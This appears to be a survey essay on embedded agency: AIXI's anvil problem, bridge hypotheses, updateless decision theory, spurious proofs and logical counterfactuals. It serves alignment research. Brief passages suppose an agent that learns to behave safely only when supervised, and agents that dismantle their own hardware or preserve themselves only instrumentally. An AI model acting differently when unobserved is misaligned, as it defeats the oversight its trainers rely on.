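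One repair is to have the agent model its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study this by applying Solomonoff's distribution to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. They test it in a very simple world where each percept is a copy of the last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the model gives to the whole string of percepts falls towards zero, so it never properly learns the rule. If they rescale the model's predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment. The action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent would ever choose one.

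AIXI also has trouble with other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is not in the class of environments it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI, and the usual guarantees about its learning no longer apply.

### The anvil problem

Suppose someone built AIXI anyway, put it in a robot and let it design its own experiments. It might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what would happen. Yudkowsky named this the anvil problem. AIXI compares actions by the percepts and rewards that would follow, so it has to predict what it will observe after the anvil lands. According to Bensinger, it can't represent the correct prediction, which is that it will observe nothing.

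One could add programs that halt, but Bensinger replies that they would start at a disadvantage and never recover. If it takes 20 extra bits to specify "stop when the anvil lands", the halting program starts with about a millionth of the weight of a similar program that continues. Both predict the same data until the anvil lands, so nothing AIXI observes can change the ratio.

Three AIXI specialists commented, and Bensinger published their replies anonymously. One pointed out that AIXI already considers programs that stop producing output, either because they halt or because they run forever without producing more. This can count as a belief in death. The specialist estimated the prior probability of dying at step *t* as about 2^(−K(*t*)), where K(*t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *t*, and suspected that suitable experience could raise the probability close to 1.

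*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) later formalised this idea. Because some programs stop, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. For an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state in which every later reward is 0, so whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on the range of its rewards. If they all lie between −1 and 0, an agent that knows its environment will seek death. The claim that AIXI can't represent its own death is therefore too strong, though AIXI may still fail to expect its death when an anvil is falling.

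Another specialist saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward, which AIXI can predict. If AIXI drops an anvil on itself before learning that this is harmful, it makes a mistake that any learner, including a child, could make. Its trainers could teach it caution by giving it very low rewards whenever it tried something dangerous.

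In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) doubts that such training would teach the right lesson. If people punish AIXI for going near a cliff, it may notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near a button, and infer that the cliff is safe when nobody is supervising. Humans can learn that they are mortal without dying, because they see other people die and take themselves to be similar. AIXI can't fully model another AIXI, so it has less reason to conclude from another's destruction that it could be destroyed too.

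A comment under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* shows how the anvil problem depends on the choice of bridge. Suppose one of AIXI's programs simulates the physical universe and then applies a function *f* that extracts AIXI's percepts from it. AIXI would then have found a bridge without anyone building one in. But if a row of capacitors stores the percepts, *f* might read the charge on those capacitors, or it might read the electric field at the points in space where they are. The two versions agree as long as the machine is intact. After an anvil destroys the capacitors, there is still a field at each of those points, so the second version goes on predicting percepts. AIXI can't use detailed knowledge of physics to determine which version is right.

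The specialists also thought that AIXI could learn enough about its body by observation to consider modifying it. If someone rewired the robot so that a command for the left arm moved the right one, AIXI would treat this as one more fact about its environment. This covers changes to what an action does, but not to the hardware that selects the action. Another commenter pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given, so the circuits that compute them would seem to do nothing except draw power and produce heat. A careful AIXI might remove them to protect the rest of the machine, and it would have more reason to do so the better it understood its hardware. Someone replied that a sensible agent leaves alone any part of itself that it doesn't understand, which is good advice but requires the agent to know which parts are its own.

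The specialists weakened the case against AIXI. One thought that these difficulties would arise only far above human intelligence, and another expected approximations of AIXI to perform well in the real world. Bensinger also distinguishes the anvil problem from Cartesianism, since an agent could accept that its experiences will end and still treat its computations as outside the physical world. AIXI is still flawed, because none of its hypotheses represents its choices as the product of a machine that can break.

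### Could an agent do without bridges?

Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, posted on 25 January 2014, calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". A designer has to draw a permanent line between two kinds of hypothesis and decide how to penalise the complexity of each. And a scheme that works for one kind of brain may fail when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware.

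If the world is entirely physical, the division between data and world also seems to be a leftover from dualism. An agent that understood the world completely should be able to describe its own data as physical states like any others.

Bensinger accepts that there may be only one world, but denies that an agent should therefore represent it in only one way. An agent needs both perceptions and hypotheses, because its perceptions cause it to update its hypotheses. Without hypotheses, Cai would see colours but expect nothing, and without perceptions, its world models would never change. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data but not use them to update its hypotheses.

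A commenter suggested an agent that knows only about the world and represents every perception as a change in its world model. Such an agent wouldn't need a separate list of bridge hypotheses, but something would still have to determine which change a magenta signal makes. If a rule fixed that in advance, the rule would be a bridge axiom.

The only candidate Bensinger knew of that might escape the distinction was UDT, which Jim Babcock, Slepnev and Dai had all raised in earlier discussion. UDT has no updatable hypotheses, but Bensinger admitted not understanding it well enough to judge whether it solved the problem. The argument from the different roles of perceptions and hypotheses assumes an agent that learns by updating, so it can't rule out a theory whose agent never updates.

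## How is UDT meant to work without bridging rules?

In the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, someone suggested that UDT didn't have Bensinger's problem and linked to a post about the theory. Yudkowsky replied that the post seemed to describe a world already divided into a program and an environment, with fixed inputs and outputs between them.

The same complaint applies to Dai's original statement of UDT. It supplies code S, an input X and an output Y, and its sample world programs call S by name. Whoever wrote those programs had already decided which part of the world is the agent and what counts as its data. If UDT depends on someone doing this in advance, it has a Cartesian boundary much like AIXI's.

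### Slepnev's account

Slepnev answered by describing a UDT agent that works when nobody has made the cut. The agent starts with a prior over world programs. For simplicity, suppose that only one program has any weight. It is a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, like Cai's), and a computer somewhere in the grid has an operating system that runs the agent. The world program contains only the grid's rules and starting state, with no separate line for the computer, and the agent starts with no idea of what a transistor is.

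The agent also has a complete description of its own code as a program with inputs and outputs. The description can be in any high-level language, and at first nothing connects it to the grid. The agent connects the two by looking for theorems of the form "if my program implements the map *f*, the world program returns the value *w*".

To prove such a theorem, the agent might notice that some events in the grid can be read as inputs and others as outputs, and that the outputs provably depend on the inputs in the way its own code specifies. It then finds its transistors as a by-product of the proof. If the grid contains several copies of the agent that receive different inputs, the proofs can cover all of them, and the best map will coordinate them, as in Dai's problem with the outputs A and B. Dai endorsed this as an explanation of how UDT is supposed to work without explicit bridging rules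 or hypotheses.

Another participant gave a more extreme example using the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose rules fit in a few lines of code. Suppose someone starts it from a simple pattern and runs it for an immense time, until evolution inside the grid produces a structure logically equivalent to the agent's source code. The participant said that the versions of UDT that use proofs would still cover this structure, even if the person who chose the starting pattern had no agent in mind, and that Dai's probabilistic version wouldn't require exact equivalence.

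This answers the complaint about the cut. In Slepnev's account, the inputs and outputs belong to the agent's mathematical description of itself, and the world program does not need to be divided to match.

### How a program can contain its own description

Slepnev calls the agent's self-description "quined". A *quine*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own source code. It can't do this by storing a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Bensinger used this regress in a footnote to argue that no agent can explicitly represent all of itself.

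A program can avoid the regress by storing a template and filling it in. This one, in Python, calculates a fact about its own source code:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The second fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, so that `me` holds the text of all three lines. The third prints 67, the number of characters in the program, including its two line breaks. An agent would have a long reasoning procedure in place of the third line, and could use that procedure to prove theorems about `me`.

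A commenter raised quining as a counterexample to Bensinger's footnote. Someone else objected that a quine reproduces only the source code, not the contents of the machine's memory or the voltages in its circuits. Yudkowsky thought a fuller self-representation might be possible, but an agent with limited resources shouldn't bother with it.

The objection is right about quines but only slightly weakens the case for UDT. The theorems are about what the code outputs on each possible input, and the agent's memories are part of its input. The voltages are part of the world program, so the agent can reason about them like any other physical fact.

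It is less clear whether the agent needs an exact description of itself. People's picture of themselves is incomplete and partly wrong, yet they can usually find themselves on a map or in a photograph. One commenter suggested that a sufficiently intelligent agent could also recognise itself from partial knowledge. Slepnev agreed that this would be good, but said that nobody yet knew how to do it mathematically, and doubted that evolution had given people a method that is correct in general. The exact description is therefore best seen as an assumption that makes the theory precise. People can't satisfy it, though a machine may if its designers can give it its source code.

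### Searching for theorems

The agent in this account wants a fixed mathematical formula with no variables to have as high a value as possible. This goal would make no sense for a formula like 2 + 2, but Slepnev pointed out that it does make sense if the formula contains the agent. The return value of his Newcomb program is such a formula. This also works for a prior over many worlds, since the agent can treat the weighted sum of all the programs' return values as a single formula.

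The formula doesn't have to mention the agent by name. A commenter on the Newcomb program suggested a version in which the world program calls `agent1()` for the forecast and `agent2()` for the choice, while the agent knows its own code as `agent3()`. The three routines may look quite different. The agent could then reason as follows:

1. By comparing the code, it proves that `agent1()` and `agent2()` both return whatever `agent3()` returns.
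2. It supposes that `agent3()` returns "one box", and infers that the other two do so as well.
3. It puts "one box" in place of both calls and finds that the world program returns 1,000,000.

The same steps for "two boxes" give 1,000, so the agent takes one box. Nobody told it that `agent2()` was its own body or that `agent1()` was a simulation of it. It treats them identically because it considers only whether a routine's output follows from the agent's own.

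The first step is much harder in a physical universe than in this program. `agent1()` and `agent2()` become regions of a grid, or clouds of particles, and no marker shows where each begins and ends. Slepnev claimed only that UDT handles the problem in theory. A complete proof, from the laws of physics, that a particular lump of matter runs a particular program would be far too difficult, so a practical agent would have to judge what is likely. Dai's mathematical intuition module was meant to make those judgments. There is also a difficulty with false proofs, even in tiny programs.

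The theorems themselves never use the word "embed" or any equivalent. This matters because *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) lists the definition of embedding as an open question in naturalized induction. One would first need the set of worlds that contain an algorithm to score it on how well it learns about the world that computes it. Almost no programs contain the algorithm, and attempts to define exactly what it means for a program to embed an algorithm have run into trouble.

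A UDT agent can keep all the programs in its calculation. Those that its policy can't affect add only a constant to the total, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether each program contains it. Its designers still face a version of the question, since they want to know whether the robot they built is an instance of the code they wrote.

### Decisions as logical facts

Bensinger continued the series in March 2014, and Dai asked in the comments whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time writing up an already solved problem. Dai then gave a different argument for UDT's approach, starting with Fermat's last theorem.

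Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. It is a fact about numbers, but it also predicts the behaviour of physical objects. Suppose someone builds a computer to look for a counterexample and ring a bell if it finds one. If the machine works properly, the bell will never ring. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the machine is made of silicon or brass, or on anything the machine experiences.

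UDT treats a decision as a fact about what an algorithm outputs, so a decision is also a logical fact, with the same kind of physical consequences. An agent can therefore ask what would follow in the universes it cares about if its algorithm gave a certain output on a certain input.

In practice, a UDT agent can't be sure which machines run which computations. A computer that appears to be testing Fermat's theorem may have a faulty adder, and a robot that appears to run S may run something slightly different. Dai sees both as the problem of judging whether a physical system carries out a given computation. An agent that couldn't do this at all couldn't use mathematics to predict physical systems, so it would hardly count as generally intelligent. Since any capable agent needs this ability anyway, Dai concludes that it doesn't need further hypotheses that apply only to agents and their experiences.

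This argument makes UDT's claim much more plausible than it would be if UDT required a very difficult search through the laws of physics. Engineers routinely judge what computations machines perform without deriving anything from quantum mechanics. But the argument reduces one problem to another without solving the second. Yudkowsky accepted that UDT might answer one part of the question about bridges but denied that this was a full solution.

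Logical facts also help with a limit on the size of the worlds an agent can consider. Soares considers a simplified Solomonoff inductor that examines only programs that are below a certain length and take at most *t* steps between observations. To examine them all, the inductor must take more than *t* steps, so any world that contains it must too. The inductor therefore assigns zero probability to every world in which it exists.

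Someone who knows Fermat's theorem doesn't have this trouble with the computer and its bell, because they can predict the result without running any tests. The computer has to run eight million tests to check every pair of values for *a* and *b* up to 1,000, with exponents from 3 to 10. Similarly, an agent inside a world can sometimes prove what that world will do without running it from start to finish. Soares agrees that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it can't compute. That requires a theory of uncertainty about logical facts, and in 2015 Soares thought no satisfactory one existed.

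### Why the agent leaves the anvil alone

Bensinger had asked for concrete cases in which a UDT agent would behave better than AIXI, and another participant answered with the anvil problem. The agent considers an output that would make its robot drop an anvil on its own hardware. It works out from its world programs that, after the impact, much less of the world would depend on its outputs. Unless its preferences are very strange, it gives this result a low utility and does something else. The same reasoning can lead it to improve itself, because building a faster computer that runs its code would let its later outputs affect more of the world. Slepnev thought this explanation sounded right.

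A UDT agent compares the values that a world program returns, and that program keeps running after the anvil crushes the agent's computer. So unlike AIXI, the agent doesn't have to predict what it will observe afterward.

Losing control is bad only if it lowers the return value, though the explanation makes it sound bad in itself. Suppose a robot can make 10 paperclips a day for 30 days, and the world program returns the number of paperclips. The program returns 300 if the robot leaves the anvil alone and 0 if the robot drops it on itself on the first day. If the robot could melt itself down at once and become 400 paperclips, a UDT agent would choose that, because it protects its body only to the extent that its body is useful. Slepnev had earlier described agents of this kind, which can take apart their own hardware for spare parts and still achieve their aims.

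Like any other learner, a UDT agent may still drop the anvil on itself if its prior strongly favours harmless anvils. But it can learn about the danger from what happens to other machines. Suppose it gives equal weight to a world in which anvils crush computers and one in which they don't. Before deciding, it sees an anvil fall on a spare computer. Its own survival is worth 10, and dropping the anvil on itself and surviving would add 1. The expected value is 10 if it never drops the anvil and 5.5 if it always does. The best policy is to drop it only if the spare computer survived, which has an expected value of 10.5.

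The agent can learn from another machine's destruction, as Bensinger doubted AIXI could, because the same rules govern both computers in each world program.

Soares describes a harder case, in which a box contains ten prizes. An agent can take one prize in the ordinary way or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The environment therefore responds to the process of thinking as well as to its result.

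UDT deals less convincingly with the thermometer than with the anvil. A world program can include the heat from the agent's chip, so UDT can represent the danger. But a policy specifies only an output for each input, and two programs with the same policy can produce very different amounts of heat. The agent may also overheat while it is still comparing policies. The proof by Demski and colleagues that a UDT1.1 agent has no reason to rewrite itself assumed that utility depends only on outward behaviour, which is false in this game.

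The participant who explained the anvil case also pointed out that all of this describes a mathematical object. To get the benefit, someone has to build a physical machine whose behaviour depends closely enough on that object, which the participant called the hard part.

### A wire that may be inverted

An invented example shows how such an agent can deal with an unknown link between its data and the world. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit *b* to 0 or 1. A sender communicates with the agent over a wire that is equally likely to be straight, which leaves every bit unchanged, or inverted, which turns every 0 into 1 and every 1 into 0. The sender first sends a 0, which arrives as *c*, and then sends *b*, which arrives as *v*. The agent knows that the first bit sent was 0. It earns 10 if its output equals *b*, and nothing otherwise.

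Let *k* be 0 if the wire is straight and 1 if it is inverted. The symbol `^` stands for "exclusive or" (xor), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The world program is then:

```
def world(k, b):
    c = 0 ^ k
    v = b ^ k
    return 10 if S(c, v) == b else 0
```

There are two possible values of *k* and two of *b*, which makes four world programs, each with a weight of one quarter. Two of the agent's policies give these results:

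| Wiring | Hidden bit *b* | First arrival *c* | Second arrival *v* | Earned by "output *v*" | Earned by "output *c* xor *v*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| straight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| inverted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| inverted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every policy that ignores *c* averages 5, because its answer can depend only on *v*. For each value of *v*, the hidden bit equals *v* if the wire is straight and differs from *v* if the wire is inverted. These two cases have equal weight, and any answer is right in exactly one of them. Tossing a coin to choose the answer doesn't raise the average.

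The policy "output *c* xor *v*" is right every time. The agent can prove this in one line. If S implements that policy, then

$$S(c,v)=c\oplus v=k\oplus(b\oplus k)=b$$

where ⊕ also means exclusive or. All four programs therefore return 10. With four possible inputs and two outputs there are 16 policies, and this is the only one that averages 10. Four others average 7.5, six average 5, four average 2.5, and one is always wrong.

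A designer who used bridge hypotheses might give the agent two, "an arriving 1 means that the sender sent 1" and "an arriving 1 means that the sender sent 0", and have it update on the first signal. The UDT agent never states either one. Its uncertainty about what its data mean is uncertainty about how someone connected a wire, and its prior already covers that, just as it covers the hidden bit.

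In this example, a Bayesian who updates on *c* gives the same answers as UDT and gets the same payoff, because the payoff in each world depends only on the output for the input received there. AIXI could also learn about the wire, since it treats the wire as part of the environment. Learning that the wire is inverted is no harder than a case one commenter imagined, in which AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera, sees the world upside down, and works out by experiment that the world itself has not turned over.

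The difference appears when the doubtful link lies inside the agent. In the code above, `S(c, v)` is a label added for the reader. In an unlabelled version, the last line would simulate a chip with two input pins, an output pin and many transistors, each at a high or a low voltage. The agent would first have to prove that if the input pins carry *c* and *v*, with high voltage read as 1, the output pin ends up carrying S(*c*, *v*). Bensinger's AI with the microscope also faced the question of whether a positive voltage stood for 1 or for 0, but this agent answers it as a step in a proof. If it tries reading high voltage as 0, the circuit will generally not match the agent's source code, and the proof will fail.

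If the agent doesn't know how the manufacturer built the chip, its prior includes world programs with both designs, and the agent proves a different lemma for each. AIXI can't treat its own chip this way, because its hypotheses describe only the signals it sends and receives.

The same method covers the link between a decision and a movement. Suppose the incoming wire works correctly, but the wire from the chip to the robot's arm may invert its signal. The robot first sends a test signal of 0 along that wire, and a sensor reports the result as *c*. The hidden bit *b* then arrives unchanged as *v*, and the agent earns 10 if the signal that reaches the arm equals *b*. The best policy is again to output *c* xor *v*. If the wire inverts its signal, the agent outputs the opposite of *b* and the wire turns it back into *b*. A theory with explicit bridging rules might need one rule for sensation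 and another for action, but here both links are facts about how the robot is wired.

### What the proof search replaces

The earlier calculations gave a policy π the value

$$V(\pi)=\sum_w p(w)\,u\big(w,\pi(o(w))\big)$$

To use this formula, someone has to supply *o(w)*, which fixes what counts as the agent's data in each world, and *u(w, y)*, which fixes what happens there if the agent outputs *y*. On Slepnev's account, the agent needs neither as a separate ingredient. It uses

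$$V(\pi)=\sum_w p(w)\,G(w,\pi)$$

where *G(w, π)* is the value in theorems of the form "if S implements π, world program *w* returns *G(w, π)*". The proof search therefore replaces the whole route from a world and a policy to a result. The input may still appear along the way. In the wire example, the proof for the inverted wire with *b* = 1 passes through the fact that the chip receives (1, 0), which is the value of *o(w)* in that world. But the agent derives this fact from the world program, and it would be free to use a proof that didn't mention any input.

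This also removes the difficulty with copies. Dai's problem with two copies has no single *o(w)*, but *G(w, π)* is still well defined. It is 20 if the policy gives the two inputs different outputs, and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't have to decide which copy it is before it chooses a policy. After it chooses, the code running in each copy looks up the policy's entry for the input it received. This step needs no bridging rule because the input is already an argument of S, in the format that S reads.

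UDT needs two ideas to do without a stated bridge: the agent never updates, and it treats its policy as a logical fact and works out the consequences. Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* credits UDT's lack of updatable hypotheses, which is only part of the explanation. An agent that updates has to ask how probable its data are in each world, so it needs to know what its data would look like there. Without updating, it can skip this question. But the urn calculation was updateless too, and it still relied on a line of code that passed the list of past draws to S. The agent needs the second idea to do without that line.

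A UDT version of Cai needs a world program that includes its sensors and the machinery that runs its code, as well as its three-by-three grid. The grid alone isn't enough, because nine tiles have no room for a program that predicts colours. Bensinger acknowledges that Cai's computations must either take place outside the grid or show that the real world is more complicated than Cai supposes. If the world program contained only the grid, the tiles would change in the same way under every policy, and *G* would be constant.

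In that larger program, a rule that grey tiles to the west look yellow needs a physical mechanism, such as a filter over the western sensor. The filter makes the world program longer, and a prior that favours short programs penalises it like any other added length. A UDT designer therefore doesn't have to set separate penalties for bridges and physics. The prior still has to separate worlds that produce the same data.

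Bensinger's apricot universe, with its elaborate links from atoms to experiences, becomes harmless for a similar reason. If the apricot would behave the same way whatever S output, *G* has the same value for every policy, so the apricot does not affect the choice.

The agent needs more from the rest of its design than AIXI does. It needs a prior over whole worlds and a utility function that applies to what those worlds contain, although nobody may know how to describe a paperclip in terms of cells or particles. It must also find a value of *G* for every policy it compares, including those it will never carry out.

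## Can the agent work out what would follow from a policy it does not carry out?

Slepnev's account of UDT without bridging rules relies on theorems of the form "if S implements the policy π, world program *w* returns *G(w, π)*". The agent compares these values for all its policies but carries out only one. For every other policy the "if" part is false, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after it. If S in fact implements policy A, then "if S implements B, the world returns 0" is true, and so is "if S implements B, the world returns a million". *G(w, B)* therefore has no unique value, and a search for theorems could return any number.

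### Five dollars or ten

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles that face an agent made of the same parts as its world, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show the damage this can do. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about the money. The world program returns 5 if `agent()` returns 5, and 10 if it returns 10. The agent knows both pieces of source code. In outline, it runs this:

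```
def agent():
    search for a proof, up to a length limit, that
        (if agent() == 5 then world() == x) and
        (if agent() == 10 then world() == y)
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Let P be the statement "if `agent()` returns 5, the world returns 5, and if `agent()` returns 10, the world returns 0". P is false if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, P is true, because its first half is correct and the "if" part of its second half is false. So two outcomes are consistent. Either P has no proof and the agent takes the $10, or the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5, which makes P true.

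Löb's theorem settles which story is right. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. With □ for "is provable", this is

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, even a reliable system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it also proves P. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1.

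The agent's formal system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*.
2. By its code, the agent returns 5.
3. The world returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is true too.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the source code, so the system proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

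The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof. Each step is valid, but the conclusion is true only because the agent acted on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since an agent that stopped searching sooner might have missed the proof and taken the $10.

The code is biased, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof that compares the two actions, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10 here because the proof that correctly ranks the $10 higher is very short.

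That agent isn't safe in general. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate search routine, which looks only for a proof that the worse action is best. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, the routine finds one, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the branch of the world program that returns 10 first runs a long calculation. A spurious proof can skip the calculation that a genuine proof has to follow, so the spurious proof may now be shorter. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof. Dai's mathematical intuition module therefore has to do more than avoid errors, since valid theorems alone can lead an agent to any action.

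People find the problem easy because they treat the world as a function that takes the agent as an input. They put in a program that always returns 10, run the world, and see that the world returns 10. In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers building the agent this way but decides against it, because the aim is to understand agents that can find their own copies by deduction. According to Demski and Garrabrant, most of the work is in separating the agent from the world so that it can be an input. Diffractor's model and the infra-Bayesian agent of 2026 avoid the five-and-ten problem because their environments take the policy as an argument, but this relies on their designers having already made that separation. UDT does without a bridging rule because the agent finds its copies by deduction, and this also makes the spurious proofs possible.

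### Acting against proofs about oneself

An agent can protect itself by making sure that it never proves what it will do. Nesov suggested a rule for this, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into an algorithm. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. It can therefore also tell whether a statement has a proof, since a program can search for one and stop when it succeeds. The agent uses the oracle to consult a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, in three steps:

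1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves would follow from it. Give up if some action has none.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe. In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields $42. This would contradict the $1,000,000 result, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the first step, the agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, this can't happen. Each action therefore has exactly one provable utility, and the agent takes one box. By the same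 argument, the agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

In the new version, the agent takes whichever action the system proves to be best, if there is one. Someone who assumes that the system is sound can work out what the agent will do, but the system can't, because it can't prove its own soundness. So even though the agent's choice is determined, the system can't prove that the "if" parts are false and then derive arbitrary consequences from them. Slepnev's earlier version instead limited the length of proofs, but nothing in the problem determined what the limit should be.

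Often there is no proof of what an action would lead to. Slepnev thought the model worked for problems in which the consequences of each action are easy to prove, but he had no good answer for games between players with different payoffs or different algorithms. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* adds that the algorithm fails when utilities can be any real number, because it assumes the agent can always tell which of two utilities is higher.

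Benson-Tilsen asks whether the odd first step is necessary. The agent in this paper has an oracle but skips that step. For each action, it goes through the possible outcomes in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove would follow. It then takes the action with the highest recorded outcome. If it can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove that every outcome would follow, so it records the first outcome in the order for that action.

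Suppose the agent tests 0 first for taking the $10, and 5 first for taking the $5. If it proved that it won't take the $10, it would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so take the $5. The statement "I won't take the $10" would therefore be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. If the agent tests 10 first for taking the $10, this argument fails and the agent takes the $10.

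Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible outcome for every action is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. Under this strategy, a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible. The agent would then take an action that it had proved it wouldn't take, so a sound system contains no such proof. The strategy therefore has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen finds it unappealing because the agent deliberately cripples its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that a UDT agent free to edit its own code would keep the strategy.

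### A rock that says "Low"

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2015), uses the same search order in an algorithm called proof-based UDT. The algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the policies. It returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice rather than as a practical program, since it needs an oracle.

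The argument about soundness protects the algorithm when it evaluates its own choice. But a definition of the best choice should also work for other agents, and the algorithm's does not. Consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" yields 3, "Medium" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. Arithmetic proves that this program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the world yields 3, or any other amount. The algorithm may therefore name "Medium" as the program's best choice, although "High" yields more.

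One could reply that a program with a constant output makes no choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complicated an algorithm has to be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one, but they have no answer. The example suggests that the repairs work because of how the agent would act on a proof about itself, and that "if S implements π" still doesn't express what people mean by "if S had implemented π".

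### Conditioning or intervening

Dai's original theory used probabilities rather than proofs, and Dai has said that UDT was always meant as a variant of evidential decision theory. On this reading, the agent compares policies by conditioning on the statement "this source code implements π". Other researchers mostly preferred a variant closer to causal decision theory, but Dai considered the evidential one simpler and wanted to keep it until there was conclusive evidence against it.

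Conditioning has its own form of the five-and-ten problem. If the agent is certain that it won't take action *a*, then

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid a)=\frac{P(\text{outcome and }a)}{P(a)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. The agent could allow for a small chance that its hardware fails, so that no action has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply with an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably broken, and other bad things are likely to follow. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about where the right-hand path leads.

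The agent could also occasionally try each action at random, which is called epsilon-exploration. It would then learn what follows from a rare random action, which may differ from what follows from a policy of taking that action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might still hire an applicant who would steal only as a rare random experiment, but would reject one with a policy of stealing.

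In the discussion under the post on spurious proofs, Slepnev pointed out that the random deviations help in Newcomb's problem only if the agent and the predictor's model of it deviate together. To arrange that, the designer has to tell the agent where its copies are, but the proof search was supposed to make locating the agent unnecessary.

Logical counterfactuals are the main alternative to conditioning. The agent imagines that its algorithm returns a different output, changes whatever depends on that output, and keeps everything else fixed. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that uses a graph, in which one node represents the agent's algorithm and arrows lead from it to everything that depends on it. The agent sets the node to each policy in turn and follows the arrows. Setting the node cuts it off from whatever normally determines it, so the agent's knowledge of its own code no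 longer interferes.

However, someone has to draw the graph, and nobody knows how to derive it from a model that describes the world as molecules. The graph would have to include copies of the agent written in other programming languages. It would also need partial copies, such as an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and agents that have only a rough model of the agent.

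The two readings can recommend different outputs, as an invented example shows. An agent receives $100 if some arithmetical claim C is true, and loses $1 if it outputs B rather than A. It hasn't worked out whether C is true, and its output has no effect on C. Suppose its incomplete reasoning gives C a probability of 60% if its algorithm outputs B and 50% if it outputs A. If the agent conditions on its output, it values B at $59 and A at $50, so it outputs B and gives up $1 for evidence that C is true. If it holds the probability of C fixed, A is better by $1.

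The second answer looks right. But in Newcomb's problem, "the predictor's program returns one box" is also a claim about what a computation outputs, and an agent that held the probability of that claim fixed would take both boxes. A theory of logical counterfactuals has to specify which mathematical facts vary with the agent's output and which stay fixed, even though none of them can vary. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that the question is clearly meaningful.

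The evidential reading needs no such list. A defender can add that the link between C and the output should disappear as the agent learns more about its own reasons, which is how the philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in ordinary cases. This is a reasonable defence of Dai's preference, but it places competing demands on the agent, which must know enough about itself to remove accidental correlations but not so much that the probability of any policy falls to zero.

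### Reasoning that takes time

An agent that hasn't finished thinking doesn't yet know what it will decide, so no artificial device is needed to keep it ignorant. Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian that knew its own source code would know its own decision. A real reasoner can know exactly how to calculate the trillionth digit of pi and still be unsure whether it is even, which is called logical uncertainty.

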